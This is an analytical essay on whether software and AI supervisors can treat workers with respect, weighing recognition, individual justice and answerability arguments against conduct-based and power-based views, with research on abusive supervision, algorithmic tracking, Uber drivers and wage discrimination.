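According to the recognition argument, a firm owes recognition respect to anyone whose livelihood it is about to take away. This respect is an attitude, so polite conduct may be evidence of it but cannot replace it. Only someone who can see another as a person, and who could have failed to do so, can have this attitude, which rules out software. If software makes the decision and no person adopts it as their own, nobody has respected the worker, even if the message is courteous.

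Most of the disagreement concerns the claim that respect is an attitude. Darwall's later work supports it. In a 2004 address, *Respect and the Second-Person Standpoint*, he revised his 1970s account and argued that understanding respect requires the "second-person standpoint", the perspective people take when they make claims on each other. On this view, respecting a person means accepting that she has the authority to demand certain things of you and to hold you accountable if you refuse.

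Darwall's *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint* (2007) illustrates this with a man who scrupulously avoids stepping on other people's feet. He gives the rule the highest priority but denies that anyone has the authority to demand that he follow it, so he respects the rule but not the people. Similarly, a program that never insults workers because its designers ruled out insults follows the norm without accepting that a worker is entitled to insist on it.

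Darwall also discusses a sergeant who orders a private to do ten push-ups. She outranks him, but in giving the order she assumes that he can see it as legitimate and hold himself responsible for obeying. This makes the order more than a threat, even if she reminds him that she could put him in detention. So a boss who gives an order acknowledges the worker as someone who can respond to reasons. On this account, a scanner that imposes a rate and triggers a penalty does not itself give an order. It only gives workers an incentive to keep up, and any duty to do so must come from the authority of the people who set the rate.

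The German philosopher Axel Honneth reaches a similar conclusion from a theory of what people need, in which they gain self-respect and self-esteem through recognition by others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Recognition*, most theorists in this tradition think that whoever recognizes a person must be able to understand that she is free and equal and that this limits how they may treat her.

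Honneth adds that recognition has to be visible. In *Three Models of Aesthetic Recognition*, Schaub quotes him on the importance of expressive gestures, such as a smile, which signal that we are ready to limit ourselves for another person. Schaub connects this with the feminist writer Shulamith Firestone's dream of a "smile boycott", in which women would smile only when something pleased them. The recipient learns little from a smile that someone has to give, or from "we value your contribution" in an automatic notice.

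For Susienka, respect in a high-stakes decision requires someone to "bear the moral weight". That person must understand what the decision means for the particular person it affects, endorse it and communicate it. Susienka accepts that AI systems are agents in the limited sense of pursuing goals, but thinks they lack the self-consciousness and shared vulnerability needed for this, and that even if they acquired these, they would not have the relationships from which a doctor's or judge's duties arise.

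A human manager can also fail to respect a worker. The former team leader at Amazon who left someone picking for ten hours without a greeting had every capacity that Susienka lists. A tired manager who dismisses the picker because she is fourth on a list of names below quota gives her no more recognition than the software would. Honneth calls this forgetting recognition: social practices can lead people to see others as objects, although they once knew better. The argument therefore shows at most that respect requires a person, not that having a person is enough. Its defenders can reply that the manager has failed in a duty and the picker can reproach him for it, whereas reproaching a program makes no sense. That difference is real, but being able to reproach him won't help her much if he doesn't care.

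Recognition theory itself raises a harder problem for this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports broad agreement that institutions can disrespect people, because they express the attitudes of those who design and maintain them. A quota that leaves no time to use the toilet can insult pickers even if no manager on the floor means to. If so, a well-designed rule should also be able to express respect. Susienka's best answer is that such a rule respects pickers in general, but each picker deserves a response to her own situation, which the rule can't give because the people who wrote it had never heard of her.

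The view that only a person can respect a worker does not depend on how workers feel. An article summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute accepts that technology cannot intentionally recognize anyone, but argues that people can experience its treatment of them as misrecognition and suffer as a result.

### Individual justice

Individual justice means judging each case on its own merits, without generalizing from earlier ones. Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgement can meaningfully provide it.

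Binns's *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) discusses the objection that a machine-learning model judges each person as a member of a group. The model predicts from a fixed set of features, such as a picker's hourly rate and idle minutes, and treats each person like earlier people who shared those features. Anyone with the same features therefore gets the same result. Adding more features makes the groups smaller but does not eliminate them. Binns traces the objection to Aristotle's remark that some human behaviour does not allow correct general rules. German lawyers call the ideal of justice in the particular case *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*.

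Two pickers might each have 40 minutes of unexplained idle time, one from sleeping and the other from sitting with a colleague who had collapsed. If the data contain no field for helping a colleague, the software cannot tell the two cases apart. The firm could add one once somebody had thought of it, but the next unusual case would be different. A person can ask what happened, take in information that nobody planned to collect, and decide whether it excuses the worker.

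Ordinary people share the worry. Participants in the experiments reported in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) raised generalization as one of their concerns about algorithmic decisions.

But human judges also generalize. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found that simple decision trees using only a few cues could accurately model judges' bail decisions. Bail judges can consider almost anything about a defendant, but these judges apparently seldom made much use of that freedom. This weakens the claim that people who appear before a human get individual attention, but it doesn't refute it. A model can predict most decisions correctly and still miss the few in which a judge noticed something odd, and those cases matter most for individual justice.

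The law professor Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), adds that a machine can receive evidence about an individual and a human can rely on statistics. The kind of evidence matters more. In Huq's example, adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith, a laptop's screensaver shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, believes that the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend who walks past believes it because she sees it, so her belief, unlike the owner's, depends on the facts of that moment. If the screen was not blue, the owner was merely unlucky, but something must have gone wrong with the friend's eyesight.

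Huq thinks statistical evidence is often good enough for predictions, but less suitable for blaming someone for a past act. A firm may reasonably use averages to forecast how many couriers it will need on Friday, but it should not close a courier's account for theft just because couriers with similar delivery patterns have often stolen. A record of where she was is much better evidence, and its quality is the same whether software or a manager reads it.

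Conversational models weaken the individual-justice argument further. Binns was describing systems that accept a limited range of inputs, but a language model can ask the picker what happened during those 40 minutes, understand an answer that no designer anticipated, and ask a follow-up question. It learned from other people's words and cases, but managers also learn from experience. Testing could settle whether it weighs her answer sensibly and whether the firm lets it act on that answer. The recognition argument is less vulnerable, because a system can take account of everything she says without anyone acknowledging her.

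Individual attention also reduces consistency, a tension Binns discusses. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, which gave judges more room to consider individual circumstances. According to Huq, differences between judges then rose sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Binns also warns that organizations may apply human judgement unevenly, giving some people a careful look and leaving others to the algorithm. The Amazon workers who thought getting on well with managers had protected them described a small version of this problem.

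### Answerability

According to the answerability argument, anyone who exercises authority over a worker owes her a justification for their decisions. She must be able to question it, offer reasons against it, and blame someone if the decision was wrong. A program may produce explanations and even change its output, but it cannot accept blame, so a person must be answerable for the decision.

On Darwall's account, to blame someone is to say that he did wrong and should be able to see this for himself. Blame calls for a response such as an admission, an apology or an attempt to put things right. A chatbot can write "I apologize for the error", but on this view it has not taken responsibility, because it has not accepted that the worker may hold it to account.

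A human signature on the decision may not be enough either. *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), a post on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, discusses a plan in Nevada to use generative AI in disputes over unemployment benefits. The tool analyses hearing transcripts and documents and recommends whether to approve, deny or modify a claim. A human referee signs the decision if they agree and revises it if they don't, in which case the state agency investigates the discrepancy. Referees who think each case through can adopt the tool's reasons as their own. But because only disagreement leads to an investigation, a busy referee has an incentive to sign. The claimant could then receive reasons that no person had relied on.

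Susienka shares this doubt about human sign-off and cites the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that reviewers can become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for a system they only partly control.

The people who run a firm, however, remain answerable for what its software does. Somebody chose to buy the program, decided what it would measure and set the threshold for dismissal. Huq points out that people supply the reasons behind automated decisions in advance, when they design the system. The picker can therefore ask a director why anyone should be dismissed for two hours off task. This is often better than asking her supervisor why he applied the rule, since only the director can change the rule for everyone.

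But a director who can defend the threshold may know nothing about what happened to the picker. The picker also needs someone who can review her case and reverse the decision. The answerability argument supports giving every worker access to a named person with that authority. It doesn't show that this person must make the original decision, so long as the worker can reach them before the decision causes harm.

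### Huq's objection

Huq argues against a general right to a human decision, although Susienka lists Huq among the advocates of such a right. Huq's article deals with decisions by the state, such as bail and welfare, but much of the reasoning also applies to large employers.

Huq denies that a human decision maker is necessarily better for dignity. A person who appears before an overworked official faces a powerful stranger who discusses her faults and may judge her in minutes or simply dislike her. An impersonal system might spare her this treatment. Huq suggests that the preference for a human may be little more than aesthetic, and that the next generation may not share it.

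Human review can also make decisions less accurate. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. A conscientious official investigated and found the mistake, but Huq warns against generalizing from the case. Reviewers also overrule correct decisions, and studies of probation officers found that their overrides made risk assessments less accurate overall. Huq would rather give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" from a system that uses sound data and that experts regularly audit. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) adds that machine decisions should be compared with the way humans actually decide.

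This is a strong reply to anyone who expects human decisions to be more accurate, but it does not answer Susienka, who assumes that the AI decides correctly. They disagree about whether it matters in itself that someone who understands what dismissal means has decided to dismiss you. It seems to matter somewhat, since most people would think less of a manager who let a program dismiss a colleague of ten years, even if the decision was correct. But few workers would accept a much higher risk of wrongful dismissal to have a person decide, so the recognition argument cannot justify human review if the reviewers make many more mistakes than the AI.

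Huq also sets a limit that helps defenders of human decisions, saying that machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical component. Dismissal for misconduct usually has one, because someone must decide whether the worker had an excuse and whether losing the job is proportionate. Huq based this limit on the technology of 2020, and current models can discuss excuses and proportionality at length. The claim about machines' ability is therefore weaker now, and defenders of human decisions have to rely more on recognition and answerability.

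### Which decisions need a person

Susienka argues for a right to a human decision only in some high-stakes cases, and would leave the public to debate which ones. The three arguments suggest that a person is most necessary when a decision could do serious harm, passes judgement on the worker, and might depend on circumstances missing from the data.

Dismissal for misconduct meets all of these conditions, as does a permanent deactivation, whatever the platform calls it. Choosing the next parcel to pick doesn't meet any of them, because it implies no opinion of the picker, a bad choice wastes only seconds of her time, and she would gain nothing from having a manager ponder it. Nobody needs to approve each pick, but a person should decide that 420 picks an hour is a reasonable rate to demand and be ready to defend it to the people who have to meet it.

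Bonuses, shifts and ratings fall in between. A program can fairly calculate a bonus from agreed sales figures, but a person should decide whether two months in hospital ought to count against someone. Small decisions can also add up, and a long run of four-star reviews like those Elizabeth S. received at Shipt could have much the same effect as a dismissal.

A firm could also require a person only for decisions that hurt workers, and let software approve leave or clear someone of suspicion on its own. Huq warns that reviewing only one kind of result can distribute errors unevenly. With dismissals, a few more people who deserved to lose their jobs would probably keep them. Criminal courts accept a similar imbalance when they demand proof beyond reasonable doubt, and keeping such an employee usually harms a firm less than a mistaken dismissal harms a worker.

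## The view that software can treat workers with respect

A worker can observe whether her manager is civil, whether his reason for refusing her bonus is true, and whether he tells her before she has planned around the money, but she cannot observe what he thinks of her. On the conduct view, an employer owes her this observable behaviour, and software can provide it.

The rules of interactional justice concern politeness, candour, reasons and timing, and do not require the person applying them to feel anything in particular. Proponents argue that software can follow rules about outward behaviour, so software that follows these rules treats workers justly in the interactional sense. The argument is stronger when software is compared with human bosses, many of whom break the rules.

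The claim that the rules never mention an inner state may need qualifying, because lying normally involves an intention to deceive. A scoring program probably doesn't intend anything, but a defender can restate candour as a rule that messages must be accurate and must not leave out anything that would change the worker's understanding. In one way this is stricter than ordinary honesty, because a manager who sincerely passes on a wrong figure is honest but still breaks the rule.

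"Dignity" and "respect" are harder to restate. Anyone who agrees with Susienka will think Colquitt's two questions about them concern an attitude, while a defender of the conduct view will think they concern behaviour, such as whether the boss humiliated the worker in front of colleagues. Nothing in the questionnaire shows which reading is right, so the argument is much safer for the other seven questions.

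### Colquitt's questions applied to software

Some types of software can do better on these questions than others. The table compares a scoring program that sends prewritten notices, a dashboard that shows workers their own figures, and a conversational model.

| Question | Scoring program | Dashboard | Conversational model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite? | Yes, if the notice is | Hardly applies to a column of figures | Yes, in nearly every exchange |
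| Treated you with dignity? With respect? | Depends on what it measures and who sees the result | Fails if it shames people with a public ranking | Can avoid humiliating anyone; critics say respect takes more |
| No improper remarks? | Yes | Yes | Usually, but nobody checks each sentence in advance |
| Candid? | Only if the notice gives the real reason | Shows figures, but often not how the firm uses them | Only if it has access to the real reason |
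| Explained the procedure thoroughly? | Can include the full rule | Rarely shows the formula | Yes, if the firm supplies the procedure |
| Gave reasonable explanations? | One fixed reason, adequate for ordinary cases | Gives none | Yes, and can answer follow-up questions |
| Timely? | Yes | Yes, continuously | Yes, at any hour |
| Tailored to you? | Inserts a name and some numbers | Shows personal figures without the circumstances | Yes |

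Only the conversational model comes close to meeting all nine. But several failures in the other columns result from what firms choose to disclose. Without better software, Amazon could have explained on the first day how its scanners measure output, and Uber could have labelled its forecasts as forecasts.

As Colquitt et al. (2015) point out, the scale measures how far a boss keeps the rules but not how far the boss breaks them. This affects any comparison between software and people. A worker could give the lowest mark for politeness both to a program that never addresses her and to a foreman who swears at her. Researchers need a different questionnaire to find out how often bosses actively mistreat people.

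### How human bosses behave

Bennett Tepper, a management researcher at Ohio State University, coined the term "abusive supervision" in 2000. It means sustained hostile behaviour by a boss, as subordinates perceive it, whether verbal or nonverbal but excluding physical contact. Tepper's questionnaire lists 15 kinds of behaviour, such as ridiculing someone or blaming a subordinate to avoid embarrassment. Workers report how often their boss does each of these things, without having to decide whether it amounts to abuse, according to QIC-WD's research summary *Abusive Supervision*.

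According to Knowable Magazine, workers rate each item from 1 ("cannot remember") to 5 ("very often"), and three or more ratings of 4 or 5 suggest that the boss may be abusive. Tepper estimates that about 10 per cent of bosses are abusive, a share that has stayed steady across workplaces and years. The main exception is American college sport, where studies by its governing body found that more than a third of coaches took an abusive approach.

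Other surveys ask different questions and get different rates:

- McMaster University's *47 million Americans are victims of workplace aggression* describes a national survey from the mid-2000s in which 13 per cent of workers had experienced aggression from a supervisor. Nearly a quarter had experienced it from customers, clients or patients, whom an AI supervisor would not replace.
- Lydecker, Geiger-Brown and Johnson received 11,874 responses from unionized employees of one US state, a response rate of about 72 per cent. Ten per cent said someone had bullied them at work in the previous six months. Among those who reported regular bullying, 72 per cent blamed a supervisor or top management.
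- In the Workplace Bullying Institute's *2024 WBI U.S. Workplace Bullying Survey* (2024), which the polling firm Zogby carried out, 32 per cent of Americans reported being bullied directly. Namie (2024), the institute's director, adds that 55 per cent of the bullying came from above. The institute campaigns on the issue, and its definition includes sabotage of someone's work.

Workers may also excuse some hostile behaviour by their supervisors. Robert Lount and colleagues surveyed nearly 600 full-time US workers about their current supervisors, as reported in Fortune (2025). Lount describes a halo effect, in which people assume that a boss who performs well has other good qualities, and so may not regard hostile behaviour as abusive. Tepper's questionnaire reduces this problem by asking about specific acts, but workers still have to judge whether a joke was ridicule.

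Most bosses are not abusive, but that is a low standard. HR Dive reports that in a Gallup poll published in January 2025, only 37 per cent of US employees strongly agreed that they are treated with respect at work, down from 44 per cent in 2020 and 2021. HRO Today's *Respect at Work Returns to Record Low* puts the figure at 32 per cent for on-site workers who cannot do their jobs remotely, a group that includes most people supervised by scanners and apps. Workers who agreed, but not strongly, may have no complaint, so these figures do not mean that two-thirds of workers are treated disrespectfully.

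Software has some advantages over human supervisors. Tepper told Knowable Magazine that hostile bosses choose their targets, and that pressure from above and large gaps in power make abuse more likely. In a 2017 study of 165 pairs of supervisors and employees, bosses were especially likely to lose their tempers with high performers who showed them disrespect. A scoring program doesn't get angry. A firm can also test a conversational model on thousands of invented disputes before deploying it, which it can't do with a newly promoted manager. But executives who want more output can still put pressure on workers by raising the quota.

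Tepper's own list also shows how software could mistreat people without insulting them. The items in *An initial validation of Tepper's Abusive Supervision Scale* include invading someone's privacy, bringing up past mistakes, giving no credit for hard work, breaking promises and giving someone the silent treatment. A picker whose scanner logs every pause, whose old warnings stay on file and whose rate ignores heavy parcels could reasonably give high scores on the first three. Those scores would suggest abuse if the supervisor were human. Tepper had hostile people in mind, so the same scores for software would not show hostility, but the worker would still have grounds for complaint on all three items.

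The comparison also depends on whom the software replaces. Workers with an abusive boss would probably gain from a courteous system, but automating supervision throughout a warehouse also removes the good managers. A bad rule in the software affects the entire workforce, whereas a bad manager can mistreat only one team.

### Tracking without a human judge

Some people would rather be tracked by software than by a person. *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) tested this in five experiments with 3,499 participants. Each compared tracking by an algorithm with similar tracking that involved a person, usually to analyse the data.

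They reasoned that people who know someone is watching worry about being judged, try to behave in ways the observer will approve of, and feel less free. Without a human observer, the same data may seem more like useful feedback and less like control.

In the first experiment, 117 undergraduates chose an app to track them during a practice test. Both versions supposedly raised performance by 65 per cent, and both sent feedback by text message. Seventy-nine per cent chose the version run by an algorithm. When participants later described the test, 17 per cent of those who thought only an algorithm had tracked them mentioned worries about judgement, compared with 36 per cent of those who thought a person was involved.

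The second experiment presented 215 MBA students with two hypothetical jobs with the same pay, city and industry. Both employers used badges to track social interactions, but an algorithm analysed the data at one and a human analyst did at the other. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students rated their likelihood of accepting at an average of 3.54 for the algorithm and 2.66 for the analyst. They expected to worry less about being judged and to feel more autonomous with the algorithm, and these differences statistically accounted for much of the preference.

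Neither job appealed to participants much, and both scored below the midpoint of the scale. When Raveendhran and Fast repeated the experiment with a third employer that didn't track anyone, people preferred that one. In the fourth experiment, 82 per cent of participants liked an imagined workplace without monitoring, compared with 47 per cent when an algorithm did the monitoring and about 41 per cent when a person did. The results show that many people dislike being monitored by an algorithm, but less than being monitored by a person.

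The third experiment comes closest to supervision. Some of the 1,101 employed participants were told that the company would use the data only to help them develop, and others that it would use the data for business and personnel decisions. Participants still preferred the algorithm when the data would be used for decisions, by 2.91 to 2.59. But the algorithm only analysed the data, and participants were not told that it would make the decisions. Raveendhran and Fast suggest that people who accept automated tracking may object to automated personnel decisions.

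Workers may also prefer software because they expect it to be less biased. The fifth experiment asked 1,003 people to imagine working in an airline's call centre that offered an optional tracking smartwatch. They rated feedback from an algorithm as more trustworthy and unbiased than feedback from a person, by 4.56 to 4.20 out of 7, which partly explained why they were more willing to accept the watch when the feedback came from an algorithm. The experiment did not single out people who expected a manager to discriminate against them, although they have the most obvious reason to want an algorithm. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?* describes surveys in which people mostly chose between human and algorithmic decision makers by cost, speed and number of mistakes. Those surveys covered everyday situations, but a worker who has seen a manager play favourites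 could choose on the same grounds.

These experiments support part of the conduct view because they show that the absence of a person can be a relief, but they don't show that people felt respected. In Darwall's terms, the participants wanted to avoid an unfavourable appraisal, and someone can want that while still wanting recognition as a person. The relief may also be smaller with a conversational supervisor, since Raveendhran and Fast expect human-like features to bring back the fear of judgement.

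### Fair decisions and a sense of support

In *Fairness in Algorithmic Management*, Jabagi, Croteau and colleagues (2024) surveyed 435 Uber drivers, who work under algorithms. They asked how fair the drivers found the app's procedures and outcomes, and measured their perceived organizational support, which is the belief that an organization values one's work and cares about one's well-being. Some scholars had doubted that platform workers, who come and go and rarely meet anyone from the company, could feel such support.

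In a survey of drivers, those who thought the algorithms fairer tended to feel more supported, particularly if they also thought the outcomes were fair. *Do algorithms play fair?*, a journal article on the survey by Jabagi, Croteau and colleagues (2025), also links perceived fairness to job satisfaction. It describes the algorithms as social agents of the organization, which fits the idea that a company can show its regard for workers through the rules it builds into software.

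The survey is correlational, so it cannot show that fairer algorithms made drivers feel supported. Drivers who earn well may view both the algorithm and the company favorably, and those who already trust Uber may be more inclined to judge its software fair. The survey covered procedural and distributive justice, so it provides little evidence about whether courteous messages or good explanations would have the same effect.

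According to Université Laval's *Les algorithmes gestionnaires d'Uber sont-ils perçus comme équitables?* (2025), drivers judged the fairness of performance ratings by consistency, lack of bias and ethical standards. The chance to give their views or contest a decision affected how fair they found the app's matching of drivers with passengers but, unexpectedly, not how fair they found the ratings. Nura Jabagi, who led the study, attributes the difference to transparency, because drivers understood the rating system better than the matching system. The finding supports the conduct view, since software can be consistent and a firm can publish its rules. It doesn't make appeals unnecessary, because a driver who thinks a rating system is fair in general may still need to challenge a one-star review from a passenger who lied.

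### Whether conduct without concern is enough

Critics can object that courtesy without concern is only a performance. A conversational model that writes "I know this is hard to hear" uses a sympathetic manager's words without feeling sympathy, and a worker who realizes this may find the message worse than a blunt one.

The usual reply is that employment norms have always regulated conduct. A company can require managers to give reasons and forbid them to shout, but it can't order them to care. The Workplace Bullying Institute defines bullying as repeated mistreatment, such as threatening or humiliating conduct, so a manager who humiliates people is a bully even if he sincerely believes it is for their own good. Employers also ask workers for courtesy they may not feel, as Uber did when it made drivers depend on passengers' ratings. If a company accepts that courtesy as good service, it can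 hardly call the same standard meaningless when it applies to the driver's boss.

This reply works for minimum standards, but many workers want more. Gallup regularly asks US employees whether their supervisor, or someone at work, seems to care about them as a person. In Gallup's *U.S. Employee Engagement Declines From 2020 Peak* (2026), 41 per cent of Generation Z and younger millennial employees strongly agreed in 2025, down from 54 per cent in 2020. A warm chatbot might improve the answers, because employees are reporting only whether someone seems to care. But if the firm has the chatbot claim a concern it lacks, the chatbot breaks the conduct view's own rule of candour.

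Concern also has practical benefits that rules cannot fully replace. A manager who cares about a picker may notice her limping and move her to lighter work, even if no policy covers it. Software can do this only if someone has thought to build in that ability and the firm lets it act when doing so costs money. Defenders of the conduct view can answer that few managers are so attentive and that workers can enforce a written rule more easily than kindness. That answer holds only if the firm accepts complaints and puts things right, so the firm's conduct must meet the standard as well as the software's.

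### Exceptional cases

Software's consistency can itself be disrespectful. If a program penalizes a picker for the time she spent sitting with a collapsed colleague, a polite message may add to the insult. Leventhal's rule of consistency requires a firm to treat like cases alike, but her case resembles a sleeping picker's only in the data.

Designers can respond by building in exceptions. The program could ignore idle time during a recorded emergency and let workers report anything else it missed. A conversational model could delay the penalty until someone had checked the worker's explanation. These exceptions remove much of the objection, but they take time, reduce privacy and sacrifice some of the consistency that made software attractive.

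If each of a warehouse's 1,000 pickers reported one unusual event a month and a manager spent ten minutes on each report, the reviews would take about 167 hours a month, roughly one full-time job. Letting the model decide would save most of this time, but it might favour workers who write fluently or have learned which excuses succeed. If the model requires proof, a worker may have to give her employer medical details she would rather keep private. Once somebody reviews her explanation, she again faces the judgement that Raveendhran and Fast's participants hoped to escape.

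A firm can reduce these burdens by making the ordinary rule more generous. If pickers could stop for 15 minutes without explanation, most would never need an exception, and the firm could keep its careful inquiries for the few cases that might lead to a warning or dismissal.

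## The view that power matters more than manner

The warehouse's owner decides whether pickers may stop for 15 minutes without explaining why. A courteous AI supervisor can announce the rule, give reasons for it and pass on complaints, but the owner still decides. People who put power first think that who makes the decision matters most. They think a worker's dignity depends on her pay, the pace of her work, control over her own time and a collective say in the rules, and that polite software may only make losing these easier to bear.

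### Private government

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gave the best-known recent account of employers' power in two lectures, *Liberty, Equality, and Private Government* (2015), which she turned into the book *Private Government* (2017). She distinguishes three kinds of social hierarchy. In a hierarchy of authority, people at the top give orders and do not have to answer to those below. In a hierarchy of esteem, people at the top despise those below and expect deference from them. In a hierarchy of standing, the interests of people at the top count, and others are free to neglect the interests of those below.

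In the book's *Introduction*, Macedo explains that Anderson thinks most American workers live under "private government", because employers can order them around and punish them with little accountability. Outside union contracts and a few other exceptions, workers keep only the rights that the law specifically guarantees. Anderson's preface gives examples. Walmart banned casual remarks on duty as "time theft". Apple's shop staff lost up to half an hour a day, unpaid, queuing for bag searches. Tyson stopped poultry workers from using the toilet, and supervisors mocked some who wet themselves. Software supervisors would not have mocked anyone, which would have been a real improvement, but they could have enforced the same ban.

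The philosopher Niko Kolodny, who comments on Anderson's lectures in the book, considers whether the trouble with bosses is that workers live under a person's discretion instead of general laws. He doubts it, because people also make and administer laws. He thinks it matters more that citizens of a democracy can hold those who govern them to account as equals, which workers cannot do with a boss. If he is right, a scanner that applies one rate to every picker may make the employer's authority less arbitrary than a foreman's whims would, but the pickers remain subordinate to whoever set the rate.

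Kolodny also gives reasons to worry less about bosses than about rulers. People can usually leave a job more easily than a country, they have more choice about where they work, and elected governments regulate firms. The economist Tyler Cowen, another commentator in the book, thinks Anderson exaggerates the abuses. He argues that large firms generally protect their workers' dignity, partly to attract and keep talented people.

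Anderson replies that the respect and autonomy workers get is roughly proportional to their market value. Cowen's argument seems to apply best to people with good alternatives, such as the freelance programmers who accepted a public "karma" score, and less well to a picker whose other options are equally bad. Anderson accepts that firms need hierarchies and that full workplace democracy may be infeasible, but wants workers to have more say than the freedom to quit gives them.

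### Different pay for the same work

Labour platforms claim that their workers are self-employed, and Anderson's history of free-market thought helps explain the appeal of that claim. She argues that Adam Smith admired markets partly because he expected them to free people from masters. A customer cannot order a baker to hand over bread, and has to offer something the baker wants. Uber drivers would have a similar independence if they really ran their own businesses, but unlike the baker, they cannot set their own prices.

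In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, the law professor Veena Dubal (2023) describes how platforms can use this power to pay individuals different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using constantly changing formulas and detailed data on location, behaviour, demand and other factors. Her definition of algorithmic wage discrimination includes how a platform allocates work, since a driver who waits longer between rides earns less per hour even if every fare is the same.

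Dubal spent more than eight years among Uber and Lyft drivers who were organizing in and around San Francisco. Many had chosen the work to escape fixed schedules, but they still judged their earnings by the hour and found them impossible to predict. Those who depended most on the income often compared it to gambling. Dietrich, a part-time driver in Los Angeles, told her, "You've got it figured out, and then it all changes."

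These drivers were probably more critical than most, because Dubal met them through protests and organizing groups, and she took part in their campaigns. Uber has denied that it varies pay by profiling individual drivers, though Dubal says outsiders cannot check this. Drivers sitting side by side have recorded different base pay offers for the same ride, which shows that offers vary but not why.

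Dubal makes her argument about power most clearly with a case from the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. A company had put AI cameras in delivery vans, and the system penalized drivers when other cars cut them off, which cost them bonuses. The *Blueprint* treated the mistake as the harm. Dubal identifies the company as Amazon and adds that the drivers worked for small contractors, which relied on these bonuses to cover wages and repairs. She asks whether the real problem is that Amazon can pay people this way at all. If Amazon corrected every error and had a patient chatbot explain each deduction, it would improve procedural and informational justice, but the contractors would still depend on a bonus that Amazon could recalculate whenever it liked.

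Even Frederick Taylor, the engineer famous for timing factory workers' movements in the early twentieth century, thought workers should know the rules. He argued that exact standards would bind bosses as well as workers and give workers something to cite in a complaint. Dubal thinks Taylor misjudged the balance of power in most workplaces, but notes that drivers whose pay formula is secret lack even this protection.

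She writes that disclosing roughly how the formula works might make drivers feel less manipulated but would do little to help them control their work or get predictable pay. The formula may also have changed by the time a court orders the company to reveal it. She therefore proposes a narrow ban on algorithmic wage discrimination that workers could not sign away. Depending on how lawmakers wrote it, a ban might also end some bonuses that drivers want. Alejandro G., the Houston driver for whom the work made no financial sense without bonuses, would need higher ordinary fares to replace them.

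### What workers are able to do and be

If satisfaction is a poor guide to dignity, researchers could instead look at what workers are effectively able to do and be, as Lamers, Meijerink and colleagues (2022) suggest in *A Capability Approach to worker dignity under Algorithmic Management*. They take this approach from the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who apply it to human development in general. At work, the relevant opportunities might include learning a skill, making decisions, earning a decent living, meeting colleagues and resisting managerial control.

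Lamers and colleagues treat software as a means that may or may not give a worker such opportunities, depending on her abilities and circumstances, the law, and the company's business model. She then decides which opportunities to use. Two freelancers could receive the same polite messages from a rating system and still fare differently. An established freelancer might be able to charge more because of her public rating. A newcomer who needs the next job to pay the rent, and cannot explain a bad review, may get nothing from the system except the fear of losing her account.

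They do not judge how well people are doing by whether their preferences are satisfied. Sen's usual reason is that people who have long had little may learn to be content with it. A courier who no longer expects to choose her hours may not complain about them, even though they still keep her from collecting her child from school.

The capability account only partly supports the view that power matters more than manner. Lamers and colleagues think algorithmic management can promote dignity as well as violate it, for example by giving workers flexible hours. Their examples of what makes a life valuable include recognition and confidence, both of which a supervisor's manner can affect. They also refuse to set a fixed list of capabilities because they think workers should decide what a dignified working life requires. Some workers may prefer a job with a civil boss to a better-paid one with a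 rude boss. Lamers and colleagues offer a framework for what to look for, but they collected no data on how often software helps or harms.

Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system can comply with data protection rules and still impose unreasonable targets, unfair schedules or excessive pressure. A warehouse could collect only the data it needs, tell pickers exactly how it uses that data, delete it on time and still demand 420 items an hour. Privacy law does offer some protection, since the French regulator fined Amazon for measuring workers' pauses too closely. But a rule about what a firm may record during pauses does not limit how fast it may ask people to work.

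### Whether courtesy pacifies workers

Given these arguments, one could suspect that interactional justice is a tool for keeping workers content without giving them anything. None of Colquitt's nine questions on it is about pay, hours or pace. Suppose a warehouse raises its required rate by 10 per cent and, on the same day, replaces its terse notices with a conversational model that explains the change and answers questions kindly. Pickers' average score for interactional justice could rise from 2 to 4 even though they were all working harder for the same money.

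Employers would have a financial reason to prefer this kind of improvement. Paying 1,000 full-time pickers an extra dollar an hour would cost about $2 million a year, assuming each works 2,000 hours. Better messages would probably cost much less. A firm that tracked only how workers felt about their treatment might conclude that better messages had solved its problem.

Anderson calls a way of describing society ideological, in the bad sense, when it hides serious problems, makes them look better than they are or lacks the concepts needed to identify them. She is criticizing free-market thinking, but the criticism would also fit a staff survey that let workers rate an explanation in five ways but didn't let them say that the target was too high.

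Justice researchers can fairly object that they never meant these nine questions to be used alone. The other eleven on Colquitt's questionnaire cover procedures and outcomes, including whether rewards reflect the effort people put in. A warehouse operator that asked all twenty would probably notice that its pickers felt worse off. The criticism is much stronger against employers who measure only treatment, or who take high scores on it as proof of dignity, than against the research.

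How easily courtesy pacifies people is also uncertain. Workers in one experiment accepted lower pay when an AI managed them, but Uber's drivers remained unhappy with fare cuts after the company used graphs to justify them. A conversational model might persuade drivers better than a graph, but they would still see their weekly earnings.

### Strain and the feeling of being a tool

If power matters more than manner, the harm should come mainly from faster work and less control. Studies published in 2026 seem to disagree about whether it does, though less than their conclusions suggest.

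Eurofound's study of algorithmic management used interviews from its survey of working conditions. *European Working Conditions Survey 2024* (2025) reports face-to-face interviews with 36,644 workers in 35 countries, including more than 27,000 in the EU. The workers were chosen by probability sampling to represent the workforce. The algorithmic management study looked only at employees and examined job strain, which occurs when the demands of a job exceed resources such as autonomy and support.

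Employees reported more strain if software scheduled their hours or monitored their performance, and to a lesser extent if it allocated their tasks. Monitoring also seemed to make strained jobs worse. Monitored employees in strained jobs reported more exhaustion, more conflict between work and family, and less engagement than the separate effects of strain and monitoring would predict. Eurofound describes this extra effect as small and found no such effect for automated task allocation. Automated scheduling may have slightly reduced the harm of a strained job.

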